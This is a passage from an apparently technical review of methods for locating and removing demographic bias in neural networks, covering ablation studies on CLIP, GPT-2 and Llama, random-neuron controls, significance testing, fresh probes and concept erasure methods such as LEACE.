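A researcher can also test for response bias by changing the question. Zhao and colleagues asked every question twice, with the two options in opposite orders, and averaged the scores to cancel any constant preference for the letter A or B. Dong and colleagues rephrased questions so that "No" meant what "Yes" had meant. In 4 of the 16 models they tested this way, the apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for the word "No". The equivalent for gender would be to ask both "Is this person a man?" and "Is this person a woman?". If an ablation has only made masculine words less likely as output, the model should still answer both questions correctly.

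### Reading an outcome task: the CLIP experiment

In an outcome task, a narrower gap can be a sign of success. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*. They had it choose among 42 professions for each of 25,416 photographs of people at work, and it was right 64.3% of the time. They ablated attention heads rather than neurons. The part of CLIP that processes images has 384 heads.

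To choose which heads to ablate, Yasser and colleagues averaged each head's output over all photographs of a profession. They measured how closely this average matched descriptions of the profession, such as "Physician", and descriptions of people, such as "Woman" or "Masculine face". A head became a candidate if it matched one description of people clearly better than the others and was also related to the profession. They tried 2,400 combinations of thresholds and kept the one that reduced gender bias most without lowering accuracy. This left four heads in the last three layers. They mean-ablated these heads, replacing each one's output with its average over all the photographs.

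Accuracy rose slightly, to 64.7%. Gender bias, which they measured with a statistic called Cramér's V, fell from 0.381 to 0.362. The statistic is 0 if CLIP's predictions for men and women in the same profession follow the same distribution, and 1 if they differ as much as possible. The average change is modest, but some professions changed a lot:

| Profession | Men before | Men after | Women before | Women after | Gap before | Gap after |
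|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 37.2% | 38.3% | 13.4% | 29.6% | 23.8 | 8.7 |
| Craftsman | 41.5% | 38.6% | 31.6% | 41.1% | 9.9 | 2.5 (women higher) |

Before the ablation, CLIP labelled 78.2% of the female doctors and 39.4% of the male doctors as nurses. Afterwards, it labelled 55.3% of the women and 36.7% of the men as nurses. Of the 179 women, it labelled 41 fewer as nurses and 29 more as doctors. It classified two more of the men correctly. The gap therefore narrowed because CLIP did better on women. Most of the change came from a single head in the final layer, and removing that head alone raised accuracy on female doctors to 26.3%.

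Response bias can make the accuracy gap misleading too. A model that answered "doctor" for every photograph would have no gap, because it would recognise all doctors, male and female. Part of CLIP's improvement comes from this kind of bias. Its accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points, and Yasser and colleagues note that it labelled more nurses as doctors. But a general shift away from answering "nurse" probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the share of male doctors labelled as nurses fell by only 2.7 points, compared with 22.9 for female doctors. The heads do seem to have carried something related to gender that made CLIP more likely to label women as nurses.

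The result for craftsmen is less clearly an improvement. After the ablation, CLIP recognised 15 more of the 158 women and 17 fewer of the 598 men, a net loss of two. Women now had the higher accuracy, which the size of the gap doesn't show. Across the 19 professions with a significant gender difference before the ablation, accuracy improved in 11, fell in 7 and stayed the same in one. Yasser and colleagues present the ablation as a way to diagnose bias, not remove it, partly because removing a head can shift errors onto another group.

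They also chose the thresholds using the same photographs and bias measure that they used to report the result, so the reported reduction is probably somewhat too large. They acknowledge this, but point out that removing random heads from the same layers left gender bias unchanged on average.

The same procedure worked much less well for age. Removing the three heads selected for age lowered the average bias only from 0.224 to 0.222. The largest age difference was among guards, where CLIP recognised 89.3% of young guards and 44.8% of older ones. After the ablation, it recognised 89.9% and 44.8%. Yasser and colleagues suggest that CLIP encodes age more diffusely than gender, but they leave open whether their selection method is worse at finding heads for age. The age data were also more limited, with a significant age difference in only 7 professions and just 29 older guards in the set.

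The final-layer head that mattered most for gender was also one of the three age heads. Removing the age heads lowered gender bias by 0.015, nearly as much as removing the gender heads did (0.019). A head chosen for one concept can have its main effect on another, and the researchers could see this only because they measured both.

### When a gap closes because both groups get worse

General damage to a model tends to narrow the gap in an outcome task. Suppose an ablation makes the model guess at random on a share s of the texts in each group, and that a guess is right with probability g. Then for each group:

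new accuracy = (1 − s) × old accuracy + s × g

new gap = (1 − s) × old gap

The guessing term is the same for both groups, so it cancels out of the gap. If a model names the occupation correctly for 80% of women and 90% of men, and an ablation makes it guess at random among 28 occupations half the time, accuracy falls to about 42% on women and 47% on men. The gap halves from 10 points to 5, even though the ablation did nothing specific to gender and made the model much less accurate on both groups.

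Philosophers and fairness researchers call it levelling down when groups become equal because the better-off group does worse. The worse-off group needn't gain anything. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) describes levelling down as a common result of methods that force a model to treat groups equally by some measure. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found that a method that adjusts the cut-offs for different groups lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and for the group with the lowest accuracy.

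The same can happen when researchers remove parts of a network. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, removed layers from the part of a speech recognition system that processes sound, and retrained the component that connects it to a language model. At first, the system made the most errors on speakers aged 46 to 65. Removing eight layers raised the share of words it got wrong by 9.9 percentage points for this group and by 19.8 points for speakers aged 31 to 45, who then had the highest error rate. The gap between the best and worst age groups narrowed only because the system became worse for every group, and least so for the oldest.

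Their results also show that a gap can seem to grow when measured as a difference but shrink when measured as a ratio. After the same removal, the error rate rose from 27.2% to 51.0% for Black speakers and from 13.7% to 26.5% for Asian speakers. The difference grew from 13.5 to 24.5 percentage points, but the ratio fell slightly, from 1.99 to 1.92. When error rates are high for both groups, the difference can be large even if the ratio is small. Kolluri and colleagues therefore used the error rate of the worst-off group as their main measure.

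A concept task can produce a small gap in the same way. Kavuri and colleagues grouped neurons by their activations and removed whole groups instead of the highest-ranked neurons. In one setting, accuracy fell to 42.7% on men and 40.5% on women. The gap narrowed from 3.3 points to 2.2, and they describe the model as more balanced but less accurate.

Those figures are hard to reconcile with a test that has only two possible answers, because a model that had lost all information about gender would still have a balanced accuracy of 50%. Here it was 41.6%, and in another setting it was 13.3%, with 16.8% on men and 9.7% on women. If every output was either "male" or "female", a balanced accuracy of 13.3% would mean that the model still separated men from women well but gave the wrong answer for most of both. More likely, the test counted some outputs as neither. The small gap would then reflect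 a model that had largely stopped producing gendered words.

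## Controls and statistics

After an ablation, accuracy can fall on one group for reasons unrelated to where the model holds the concept of gender. The model may have lost the ability to predict any text, or the removed neurons may have been important for every task. Researchers test these explanations with controls, which are extra runs that change only one part of the experiment.

| Control | Rival explanation it tests |
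|---|---|
| Remove random neurons from the same layers, with similar activations and output weights | Removing any neurons of this kind would have the same effect |
| Remove neurons chosen in the same way for another concept | The selection method finds neurons that matter for everything |
| Run the ablated model on neutral text | The model has become worse at predicting any text |
| Test general abilities, such as knowledge and arithmetic | The model can no longer follow or answer questions |
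| Test on examples that played no part in choosing the neurons | The neurons fit peculiarities of the selection examples |

### Which random neurons make a fair comparison?

The usual control removes the same number of neurons at random. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) also drew the same number from each layer. Disabling 5,228 neurons chosen for grammar, about 1.1% of the model's 458,752, changed the grammatical category of the next word in 41.2% of cases on average. Disabling the random neurons changed it in 3.6%.

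Matching by layer matters because some layers are more fragile than others. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) repeated its random control with five seeds and reports that removing random units also had a larger effect in late layers, because those layers are more sensitive. If most of the chosen gender neurons are in late layers and the random ones come from the whole model, the comparison will exaggerate how special the gender neurons are.

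Activation size matters even more. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that stay highly active whatever the task. Their broader definition of a neuron includes units in attention blocks, which gives Llama-3.1-8B about 1.2 million. Zeroing 30 of the highly active neurons reduced accuracy to zero on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual problems, while zeroing 30 random ones lowered general knowledge accuracy only from 62.7% to 60.4%.

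If a search for gender neurons happened to pick up a few of these 30, removing the chosen set would do far more damage than removing a random one, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the set held gender. Comparing it with random sets is unlikely to reveal the mistake, because a random set of 30 neurons has only about a 0.07% chance of including even one of those 30. The control sets should contain random neurons that are as active as the chosen ones.

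Matching control neurons only on the size of their output weights isn't enough. Ji and colleagues found that removing units with large weights didn't reproduce the collapse. Kavuri and colleagues removed the ten neurons with the largest output weights from GPT-2 large, and the model still gave the right last token of a sentence an average log-probability of −0.01, which is close to certainty. Removing the ten with the largest activations lowered it to −5.2.

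Two common checks do not detect such neurons. The first is mean ablation, which replaces activations with their averages. In the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, this also reduced all four scores to zero. The second is checking that different examples lead to the same neurons, but a selection can be very stable without being specific to any concept. When Ji and colleagues repeated their search with five separate groups of prompts, the resulting sets for Llama-3.1-8B overlapped by 87% on average.

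Researchers should also use more than one test of general ability. A common one is perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word (lower is better). In another model, Qwen3-8B, removing the highly active units raised perplexity on web text only from 15.7 to 19.5, but accuracy fell to zero on all four tests. Even the random removal lowered this model's mathematics accuracy from 94% to 64%, while its general knowledge accuracy stayed at 82%.

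### Neurons chosen for another concept

A stricter comparison removes neurons that the same method selected for a different concept. These are likely to resemble the neurons being tested in activation and influence, so the researcher doesn't have to match every property separately.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the top 0.1% of neurons for each of several domains in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Ablating the language neurons lowered accuracy by 19.6 points on language tasks and by 0.4 points on tasks from other domains. Ablating the other domains' neurons lowered accuracy on language tasks by 0.4 points. This last result is needed because language tasks might be easier to disrupt, in which case ablating the other domains' neurons should have disrupted them too.

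The choice of the other concept determines how much this control can show. Removing neurons for gender will probably have different effects from removing neurons for arithmetic, even if the gender neurons also affect age, names and every kind of pronoun. For a claim about gender stereotypes, the most demanding comparison is with neurons for factual gender.

### What GKnow shows about stereotype neurons

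Veloso and Schütze made that comparison. They used integrated gradients to find the neurons that contributed most when a model named the gender of a stereotyped person, such as a "nurturing person". They zeroed the top 10 or 50 and tested the model on prompts they had not used to select the neurons. The table compares the zero-ablation result for Llama-3.1-8B with those for two control sets, again as the average probability of the expected answer.

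| 50 neurons zeroed | Stereotyped prompts | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.66% | 91.49% |
| Chosen for stereotyped prompts | 47.03% | 79.86% |
| Random | 67.68% | 91.50% |
| Chosen for stereotyped prompts only | 67.96% | 91.78% |

Removing the neurons chosen for stereotypes also lowered accuracy on factual gender by almost 12 points, so those neurons are not specific to stereotypes. Removing 50 random neurons changed almost nothing, which rules out that removing any 50 neurons would have this effect. But this control is weak because most of the model's 458,752 neurons contribute very little to a given answer, so 50 random ones will usually be unimportant.

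The last row is more informative. There, Veloso and Schütze selected only neurons that ranked highly for stereotyped prompts and not for factual ones. Removing 50 of these changed none of the preferred answers, so the large effect in the second row must come mainly from neurons that ranked highly for both kinds of gender prompt.

The shared neurons may also have had higher scores, so the stereotype-only neurons could have had little effect simply because they were weaker. Comparing shared and unshared neurons with equal scores would settle this. But a separate analysis of the connections between model components also points to sharing, because the connections selected for stereotyped prompts were enough to recover the model's full performance on prompts that gave the person's gender with a pronoun.

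The preferred answers show why a benchmark of stereotypes alone would call this ablation a success. The published percentages correspond to 80 stereotyped and 182 factual prompts:

| Llama's preferred answer | Stereotyped, before | Stereotyped, after | Factual, before | Factual, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gender | 63 | 42 | 182 | 163 |
| Opposite gender | 17 | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| Neutral word | 0 | 24 | 0 | 9 |

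On the stereotyped prompts, the model gave a third fewer stereotyped answers, but it also gave fewer answers that went against the stereotype. When it chose a gender, it chose the stereotyped one 75% of the time, compared with 79% before, so the drop in stereotyped answers alone would overstate the reduction in bias. On the factual prompts, where it had made no mistakes before, it now made 19.

DiFair found a similar problem after removing only ten neurons. On sentences that specify a gender, the difference between the masculine and feminine probabilities fell from 45.6 to 40.3 points. On neutral sentences, where a smaller difference is desirable, it fell from 6.5 to 5.8 points, a change that was not statistically significant. The ablation reduced both differences by about a tenth.

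Zeroing five neurons in Olmo-7b cut the number of pronouns among its top predictions from 308 to 130. A benchmark that measures only stereotypes would count a lower probability of "she" after "nurse" as an improvement, even though the model had become less likely to produce any pronoun where one belonged.

### The controls missing from NEAT

In a hate speech test, Kavuri and colleagues removed ten neurons from GPT-2, which then predicted the last token of hateful sentences worse than a uniform guess would. They did not test neutral text as a control, so the model might have done just as badly on that.

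The individual results make general damage more likely. The ten sentences had log-probabilities between −11.6 and −12.6, and the right token ranked between about 10,600th and 19,000th. If the ablation had removed only hate speech, the effect should have depended on whether the last word was hateful or could be guessed from grammar. The similarly poor results across all ten sentences suggest that the model's predictions had largely stopped depending on the sentence.

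Kavuri and colleagues also took their test sentences from the 2,000 they had used to choose the neurons. A better design would use new hateful sentences and neutral ones of similar length from the same website. If the log-probability fell much more on the hateful sentences, that would support their interpretation.

On IndiBias, GPT-2's preference for stereotypical sentences fell to about 50%, which could mean that the bias is gone or that the model's preferences have become arbitrary. With 561 sentence pairs, a model choosing at random would pick the stereotypical sentence between 46% and 54% of the time in about 95% of tests.

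Kavuri and colleagues report how many pairs fell on each side before and after removing 11 female neurons, but not how many pairs switched, which could separate the two explanations. The model originally preferred the stereotype in 344 pairs and its opposite in 217. After the removal, the counts were 281 and 280. A precise removal of bias could produce this by switching 63 pairs away from the stereotype and none towards it. If every preference had become a coin toss, about 172 pairs would switch away and 108 towards, giving almost the same totals.

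A control for IndiBias could use pairs in which one sentence is clearly better for reasons unrelated to stereotypes, such as correct grammar. If the ablated model still preferred the grammatical sentences, that would weaken the argument that its preferences had become arbitrary.

### How precise is an accuracy gap?

Even with good controls, a gap may be due to chance, because a different sample of biographies would give different accuracies. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary from sample to sample. For accuracies a and b, measured on n and m independent examples:

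standard error of the gap = √(a(1 − a)/n + b(1 − b)/m)

If both accuracies are 95% and each group has 200 people, the standard error of the difference between the accuracies is √(2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 200) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far, 4.3 points, in each direction. Reducing the standard error to half a point would take 3,800 people per group.

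In the NEAT experiment, GPT-2 large had a measured gap of 3.28 points before the ablation. If its 400 biographies were half men and half women, the confidence interval for that gap is about −0.2 to 6.8 points, so the model may have had no gap. The gaps of more than 90 points after the ablation are far too large to be sampling error.

Because the gap is an absolute value, chance tends to make it look larger than it is. If the true accuracy is 95% for both groups and each group has 200 people, the measured gap will still average about 1.7 points. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the signed difference, such as accuracy on men minus accuracy on women.

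These formulas assume that the examples are independent, which is often wrong for questions written from templates. If each template supplies k questions and results within a template have a correlation of r, the effective number of questions is roughly:

effective number = total / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

BBQ's 600 ambiguous religion questions were built from templates, with about 24 questions per template. If answers within a template have a correlation of 0.2, the 600 questions provide only as much information as 107 independent ones, and the standard error is more than twice as large as it would be if all 600 were independent.

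### Testing the same examples before and after

Researchers usually run the same examples before and after an ablation. The best test then looks only at the examples whose result changed. McNemar's test uses two counts: b, the examples that went from right to wrong, and c, those that went from wrong to right. If the ablation has no systematic effect, the changes should go either way equally often, like coin tosses:

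McNemar's statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When few examples change, researchers can calculate the coin-toss probability exactly instead.

Suppose accuracy on 200 women falls from 95% to 90% after neurons are removed, a net loss of ten correct answers. If ten answers became wrong and none became right, the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance is 0.2%. If 20 became wrong and ten became right, that probability is about 10%, although the accuracies are the same. A test that treats the two runs as separate samples gives about 6% in both cases.

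This test works on the GKnow results even without the answers to individual prompts. Llama got all 182 factual prompts right before the ablation, so every change had to be from right to wrong. There were 19 such changes, and the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is 2 × (1/2)¹⁹, or about 1 in 260,000. Shared templates make the evidence somewhat weaker than this suggests, but the loss would still be hard to attribute to chance.

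McNemar's test shows whether accuracy changed within one group, not whether it changed more in one group than in the other. In the women's example, ten answers became wrong and none became right. Suppose that among 200 men, six answers became wrong and one became right. The drop is significant for women (p = 0.002) but not for men (p = 0.125), yet this difference in significance does not show that the ablation affected women more.

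The direct comparison doesn't support that conclusion. Accuracy fell by 5 points for women and by 2.5 for men, so the drops differ by 2.5 points. For each group:

standard error of the change = √((b + c) / n² − (b − c)² / n³)

The drop in accuracy has a standard error of 1.5 points for women and 1.3 for men, so the difference between the two drops has a standard error of √(1.5² + 1.3²), or about 2.0 points. A difference of 2.5 points could easily be due to chance, which would produce one at least that large about 22% of the time.

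### Many neurons and many tests

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. This analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

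A search for gender neurons can fail in the same way. If a researcher tests each of 458,752 neurons at the 5% level and none is related to gender, about 23,000 will still appear significant. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it here to about 0.0000001.

The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of false discoveries among the significant results, rather than the chance of making even one. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies:

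p-value at rank k ≤ (k / number of tests) × 0.05

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction ranks p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that rises with rank. The last p-value at or below its threshold counts as significant, as do all those ranked above it. Yasser and colleagues used this correction to test 42 professions for gender bias in CLIP and found significant differences for 19. The threshold at rank 19 is 0.023, while Bonferroni would have required 0.0012 for every profession.

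Veloso and Schütze mark results as significant at the 5% level and mention no correction for multiple comparisons. Their main results include 52 comparisons of probabilities across two models, so two or three would be expected to reach significance by chance even if the ablations had no effect. This doesn't affect their central finding, because the 19 one-way changes on factual prompts would easily pass a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/52, or about 0.001.

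A result can still be misleading after correction for multiple tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a version of the language model BERT that had random weights and so had learned nothing. A probe trained on its activations could still predict better than chance whether a film review was positive. The article therefore recommends comparing a result with what the same method finds in a randomised network, as well as with chance.

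A network with random weights can't name anyone's gender, so ablating its neurons can't lower its accuracy. Researchers can instead shuffle the labels "man" and "woman" among the selection texts and choose the neurons again. If NEAT's rule still chose nearly the same neurons after the labels on its biographies were shuffled, the choice would depend on the lists of gendered words rather than on the people described.

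Trying many settings and reporting the best one is another form of multiple testing. Yasser and colleagues did this with 2,400 combinations of thresholds. If the true effect were zero and the 2,400 measurements were independent, the largest would be about 3.5 standard errors above zero. Many of the combinations select the same heads, so the real exaggeration is smaller, but how much smaller is hard to estimate.

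Held-out examples avoid this problem. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) steers a model towards a concept by changing its activations, which requires choosing a layer and a strength for the change. It divides 24 concepts into four parts, chooses these settings on some of the concepts, and measures the effect on the rest. An ablation study could similarly choose its thresholds on half of the biographies and report the accuracy gap on the other half.

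### How many random sets are enough?

One random set can be unusually harmless or unusually damaging, so researchers need several. The chosen neurons can then be ranked against the random sets. With B random sets:

p-value = (1 + number of random sets with an effect at least as large) / (B + 1)

With ten random sets of neurons, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 9%, even if removing the chosen neurons has a far larger effect than removing any random set. Reaching 5% requires at least 19 random sets, and reaching 1% requires at least 99. Passing a Bonferroni correction for 42 professions at the 5% level requires at least 839.

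Yasser and colleagues tested ten random sets of heads in CLIP as controls, and the sets' effects on gender bias had a standard deviation of 0.002. The chosen heads gave a reduction of 0.019, more than nine standard deviations from the random average. This is strong evidence if the effects of random sets roughly follow a bell curve. With only ten random sets, ranking the chosen heads against them can't establish significance by itself.

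The bell-curve assumption is risky for neurons. Ji and colleagues found that a few units can do thousands of times more damage than typical ones when removed. Ten random sets will almost always miss such units, so the standard deviation of the damage they cause will be too small to show how extreme a set can be.

Testing on more texts can't make up for using too few random sets of neurons. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compared targeted ablations with matched random ones on 100 examples, using paired t-tests. Such a test can show that the difference between two particular sets of neurons would hold for other texts, but not that the chosen neurons would also differ from other random sets.

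Shuffling labels often takes less compute than running more ablations. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* randomly reassigned its tasks to domains 10,000 times and recalculated the difference between effects within and across domains each time. For language, it reports a p-value below 0.0001, the lowest that 10,000 shuffles can give.

### When random sets have a large effect too

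Random sets of neurons sometimes account for most of an effect. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to stop an image generator from drawing six concepts, including churches, parachutes and the style of Van Gogh. They selected parts of the model for each concept and measured how often a detector did not find the concept in images that were supposed to show it.

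| Parts of the model that training could change | Images without the concept |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.2% |
| Random, same number of parts | 67.1% |
| Random, about the same number of parameters | 74.5% |
| Chosen for the concept | 96.8% |

The chosen parts worked best, so the selection helped, but the random sets achieved 64% to 73% of the improvement. Without the random sets, a reader might have taken the rise from 14% to 97% as a measure of how well the method had located the concepts.

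Li and colleagues trained the selected parts for 600 steps to make the model avoid the concept, rather than simply ablating them. Training can make almost any large part of a network suppress something. Their "neurons" are also whole blocks of weights, and the six chosen for parachutes contain 11 million parameters. Ablating a random set of ten single neurons would have much less effect.

The random results are averages over only three seeds, so ranking the actual result against those seeds couldn't give a p-value below 25%. The selection rule also has a statistical weakness. It selects parts whose responses to the concept and to an empty prompt are not significantly correlated, which can happen because a part responds differently to the concept or because its responses are noisy.

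Li and colleagues also zeroed the weights of the chosen parts, which is closer to ablation. The concept was then missing from 87.5% of images, but the model also became worse at matching images to ordinary captions, and its score fell from 25.8 to 21.5. They didn't zero random parts for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 87.5% depended on choosing the right ones.

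## Checking whether the concept is still in the model

After an ablation, a model may identify people's gender no better than chance even though its activations still distinguish women from men. Researchers can check for this by training a new probe on the ablated model's activations. If the probe can identify the group, the activations still contain that information.

### Training a fresh probe

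1. Run the ablated model on labelled biographies and save the running state at the last token, after the first ablated layer and after every later one.
2. Divide the biographies into a training set and a held-out set, neither of which overlaps with the biographies used to choose the neurons.
3. For each layer, train a new linear probe on the training set and measure its balanced accuracy and AUC on the held-out set.
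4. Do the same for the intact model and for models with matched random neurons removed.

The last token matters because the model predicts the next word from there. A probe at the word "she" could read gender from the word itself. The later layers matter because attention can bring gender back from earlier words, so a drop in the probe's accuracy just after the ablation may disappear a few layers later.

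The probe will usually still succeed when researchers remove only ten neurons, so the useful measure is how much its score drops from the intact model. If ablation brought GPT-2 large's answers close to chance, but a newly trained probe on the model's final running state still scored 95%, the ablation would mainly have stopped the information from affecting the model's choice between "he" and "she".

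A probe trained before the ablation can't replace one trained afterward. For example, a model's running state might consist of two numbers. The first is 3 for every woman and 1 for every man. The second is 1 for nurses and 0 for surgeons, and 80% of the women and 20% of the men are nurses. A probe trained on this state could learn to answer "woman" whenever the first number is above 2, and it would always be right. A researcher then sets the first number to zero.

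| Person | Before | After | Old probe | Fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurse (80% of women) | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | man | woman |
| Female surgeon (20% of women) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | man | man |
| Male nurse (20% of men) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | man | woman |
| Male surgeon (80% of men) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | man | man |

The old probe now predicts "man" for everyone, so its balanced accuracy is 50% and gender seems to be gone. The fresh probe learns to use the second number and is right for 80% of each group.

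Whether that 80% counts as gender is another matter, since the probe is really reading occupation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for a related problem, in which the probe learns the task by itself instead of finding the answer in the activations. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels, and subtracts:

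selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe's selectivity, which is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels, is a different measure from the selectivity of a single unit. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 93% on random labels may simply be good at memorising words. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech had higher selectivity than small neural networks of similar accuracy. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks are not much like language. Each word in them always has the same label, so "love" can be a noun or a verb but never both, and pure memorisation is the best strategy.

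For biographies, a better control is to shuffle the gender labels within each occupation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used the same kind of control for probes that might have been relying on a state's position in a chain of reasoning. It shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes scored higher on the real labels, by an average of 28 AUC points in Llama 3.1 8B and 26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. In the two-number example, 80% of the nurses still have the label "woman" after shuffling, so the fresh probe scores 80% on the shuffled labels too, and its selectivity is zero. Before the ablation, the probe's score of 100% was 20 points above this control.

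### Erasing directions instead of neurons

Removing a neuron deletes only what that neuron adds to the running state. Researchers can instead erase a direction, which deletes everything along it, whichever neurons or attention heads put it there. If w is a vector of length 1 that a probe uses to read gender, then:

new x = x − (w · x) w

Removing one direction rarely removes the whole concept. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two methods for removing gender from word vectors. Both reduced bias by their own definitions, but the distances between supposedly neutral words still revealed gender. For example, "nurse" may stay close to "receptionist" and far from "captain" after the gender direction is removed, so its neighbours still reflect the stereotype.

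*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that repeats the erasure until no new linear probe beats guessing the most common label, then measures how much worse the model does at its main task. Elazar and colleagues tested it on BERT, whose running state has 768 numbers. They let BERT see the words it had to predict, and it got about 94% right before any erasure.

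| Property erased | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy after | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Probes detected the start of a phrase with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, but erasing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. BERT apparently did not use the information at that point, although an earlier layer may have. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure. The evidence that BERT uses part of speech is convincing because removing random directions did much less damage than erasing part of speech. Elazar and colleagues also conclude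 that BERT uses grammatical relations, but the evidence is weaker. Erasing them meant removing 738 of 768 directions, which leaves very little information of any kind, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage.

### When erasure removes the wrong thing

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) found a deeper problem with using a probe to choose what to erase in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. When gender and occupation are correlated, a gender probe tends to use both, even if gender alone would give perfect accuracy, because also using occupation lets it separate the hardest examples by a wider margin.

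Their illustration has one number for profession and one for gender. With figures added, it works like this. A classifier looks only at the sign of the profession number, so it ignores gender. The gender probe has learned the slanted direction w = (0.6, 0.8) instead of the correct (0, 1). Two people have the same profession:

| | Profession, gender | w · x | After erasure | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
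| Person A | (1, 3) | 3.0 | (−0.8, 0.6) | Changes |
| Person B | (1, −3) | −1.8 | (2.08, −1.56) | Stays the same |

The erasure has made a fair classifier treat the two differently because of their gender.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers they had trained not to use the concept, so erasure should have left them unchanged. On artificial sentences, where the task was to spot number words and the concept was sentence length, repeated erasure eventually reduced accuracy to 50%, or chance. Stopping when accuracy began to fall didn't solve the problem. In one setting, changing a sentence's length at that point changed the predicted probability by about 25 points, more than before the erasure. In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, accuracy also fell to chance whenever the concept and the task were correlated. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded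 that all these classifiers relied on the concept.

Adversarial training, in which a network learns its task while a second network is trained to predict the concept from it, had the opposite problem of leaving much of the concept in place. On two sets of tweets, it hardly reduced the classifier's reliance on the author's gender or race.

The same test would work for neuron removal. If removing the "gender neurons" also damages a classifier known to ignore gender, such damage is not evidence that a classifier uses gender.

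### What LEACE guarantees

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues (2023) replaced the repeated probes with a single formula. They proved that a linear probe can do no better than a constant output if and only if every group has the same average activation. A linear probe's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average activation, so groups with the same average activation also have the same average output. With the usual training objectives, varying the output around that average can't lower the expected loss, so a constant output does at least as well.

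LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible change to the activations. For two groups, if the activations have the same spread in every direction and no correlations, the formula is:

new x = x − [(x − μ) · d] d

Here μ is the overall average and d is a vector of length 1 pointing from one group's average to the other's. For other data, LEACE rescales the activations first and reverses the rescaling afterwards. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a common way of erasing a concept with a steering vector is the simple case of this method.

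LEACE erased part-of-speech information from BERT by removing 17 directions. The older method removed 360 and still left some of the information readable. Erasure had its largest effect on word prediction at layer 6 with the older method and at layer 11 with LEACE, so a researcher using only the older method could have identified the wrong layer.

Belrose and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models. They refitted the erasure formula for each layer because each erasure changes the input to later layers. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A less careful erasure method raised it to 3.24, which would have greatly exaggerated how much the model relies on part of speech.

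The guarantee covers only linear probes. Applying LEACE to the original two-number example shows what can remain. It sets the first number to 2 for everyone and moves the second by 0.3, down for women and up for men:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Surgeons | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average over the group | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The averages are now equal, but within each occupation, a single cut-off still separates women from men perfectly. A non-linear probe could also identify everyone's gender without knowing the occupation, because all four values are different. Even ranking people by the second number gives some information about gender, since a randomly chosen woman has a higher value than a randomly chosen man 64% of the time.

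*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes these points in general terms and also tests erased representations with non-linear probes. Non-linear probes matter for language models because the models' neurons are non-linear, so later layers may recover information that a linear probe can't. The article also describes newer methods, including SPLINCE, which preserves the relation between the activations and the task label while erasing the concept, and others that aim to make the activations completely statistically independent of the concept. Belrose and colleagues suspect that it is infeasible in general to prevent every non-linear function from recovering a concept without badly damaging the activations.

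They also tested LEACE on BERT's representations of the Bias in Bios biographies. A linear probe could no longer identify gender. The typical accuracy gap between women and men in the same occupation fell from 19.8 to 8.4 points, and accuracy on occupations fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they trained a new occupation classifier on the erased representations, the gap rose to 15.8 points. Differences within occupations, like those in the table above, could be one reason.

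### Do accuracy gaps track information?

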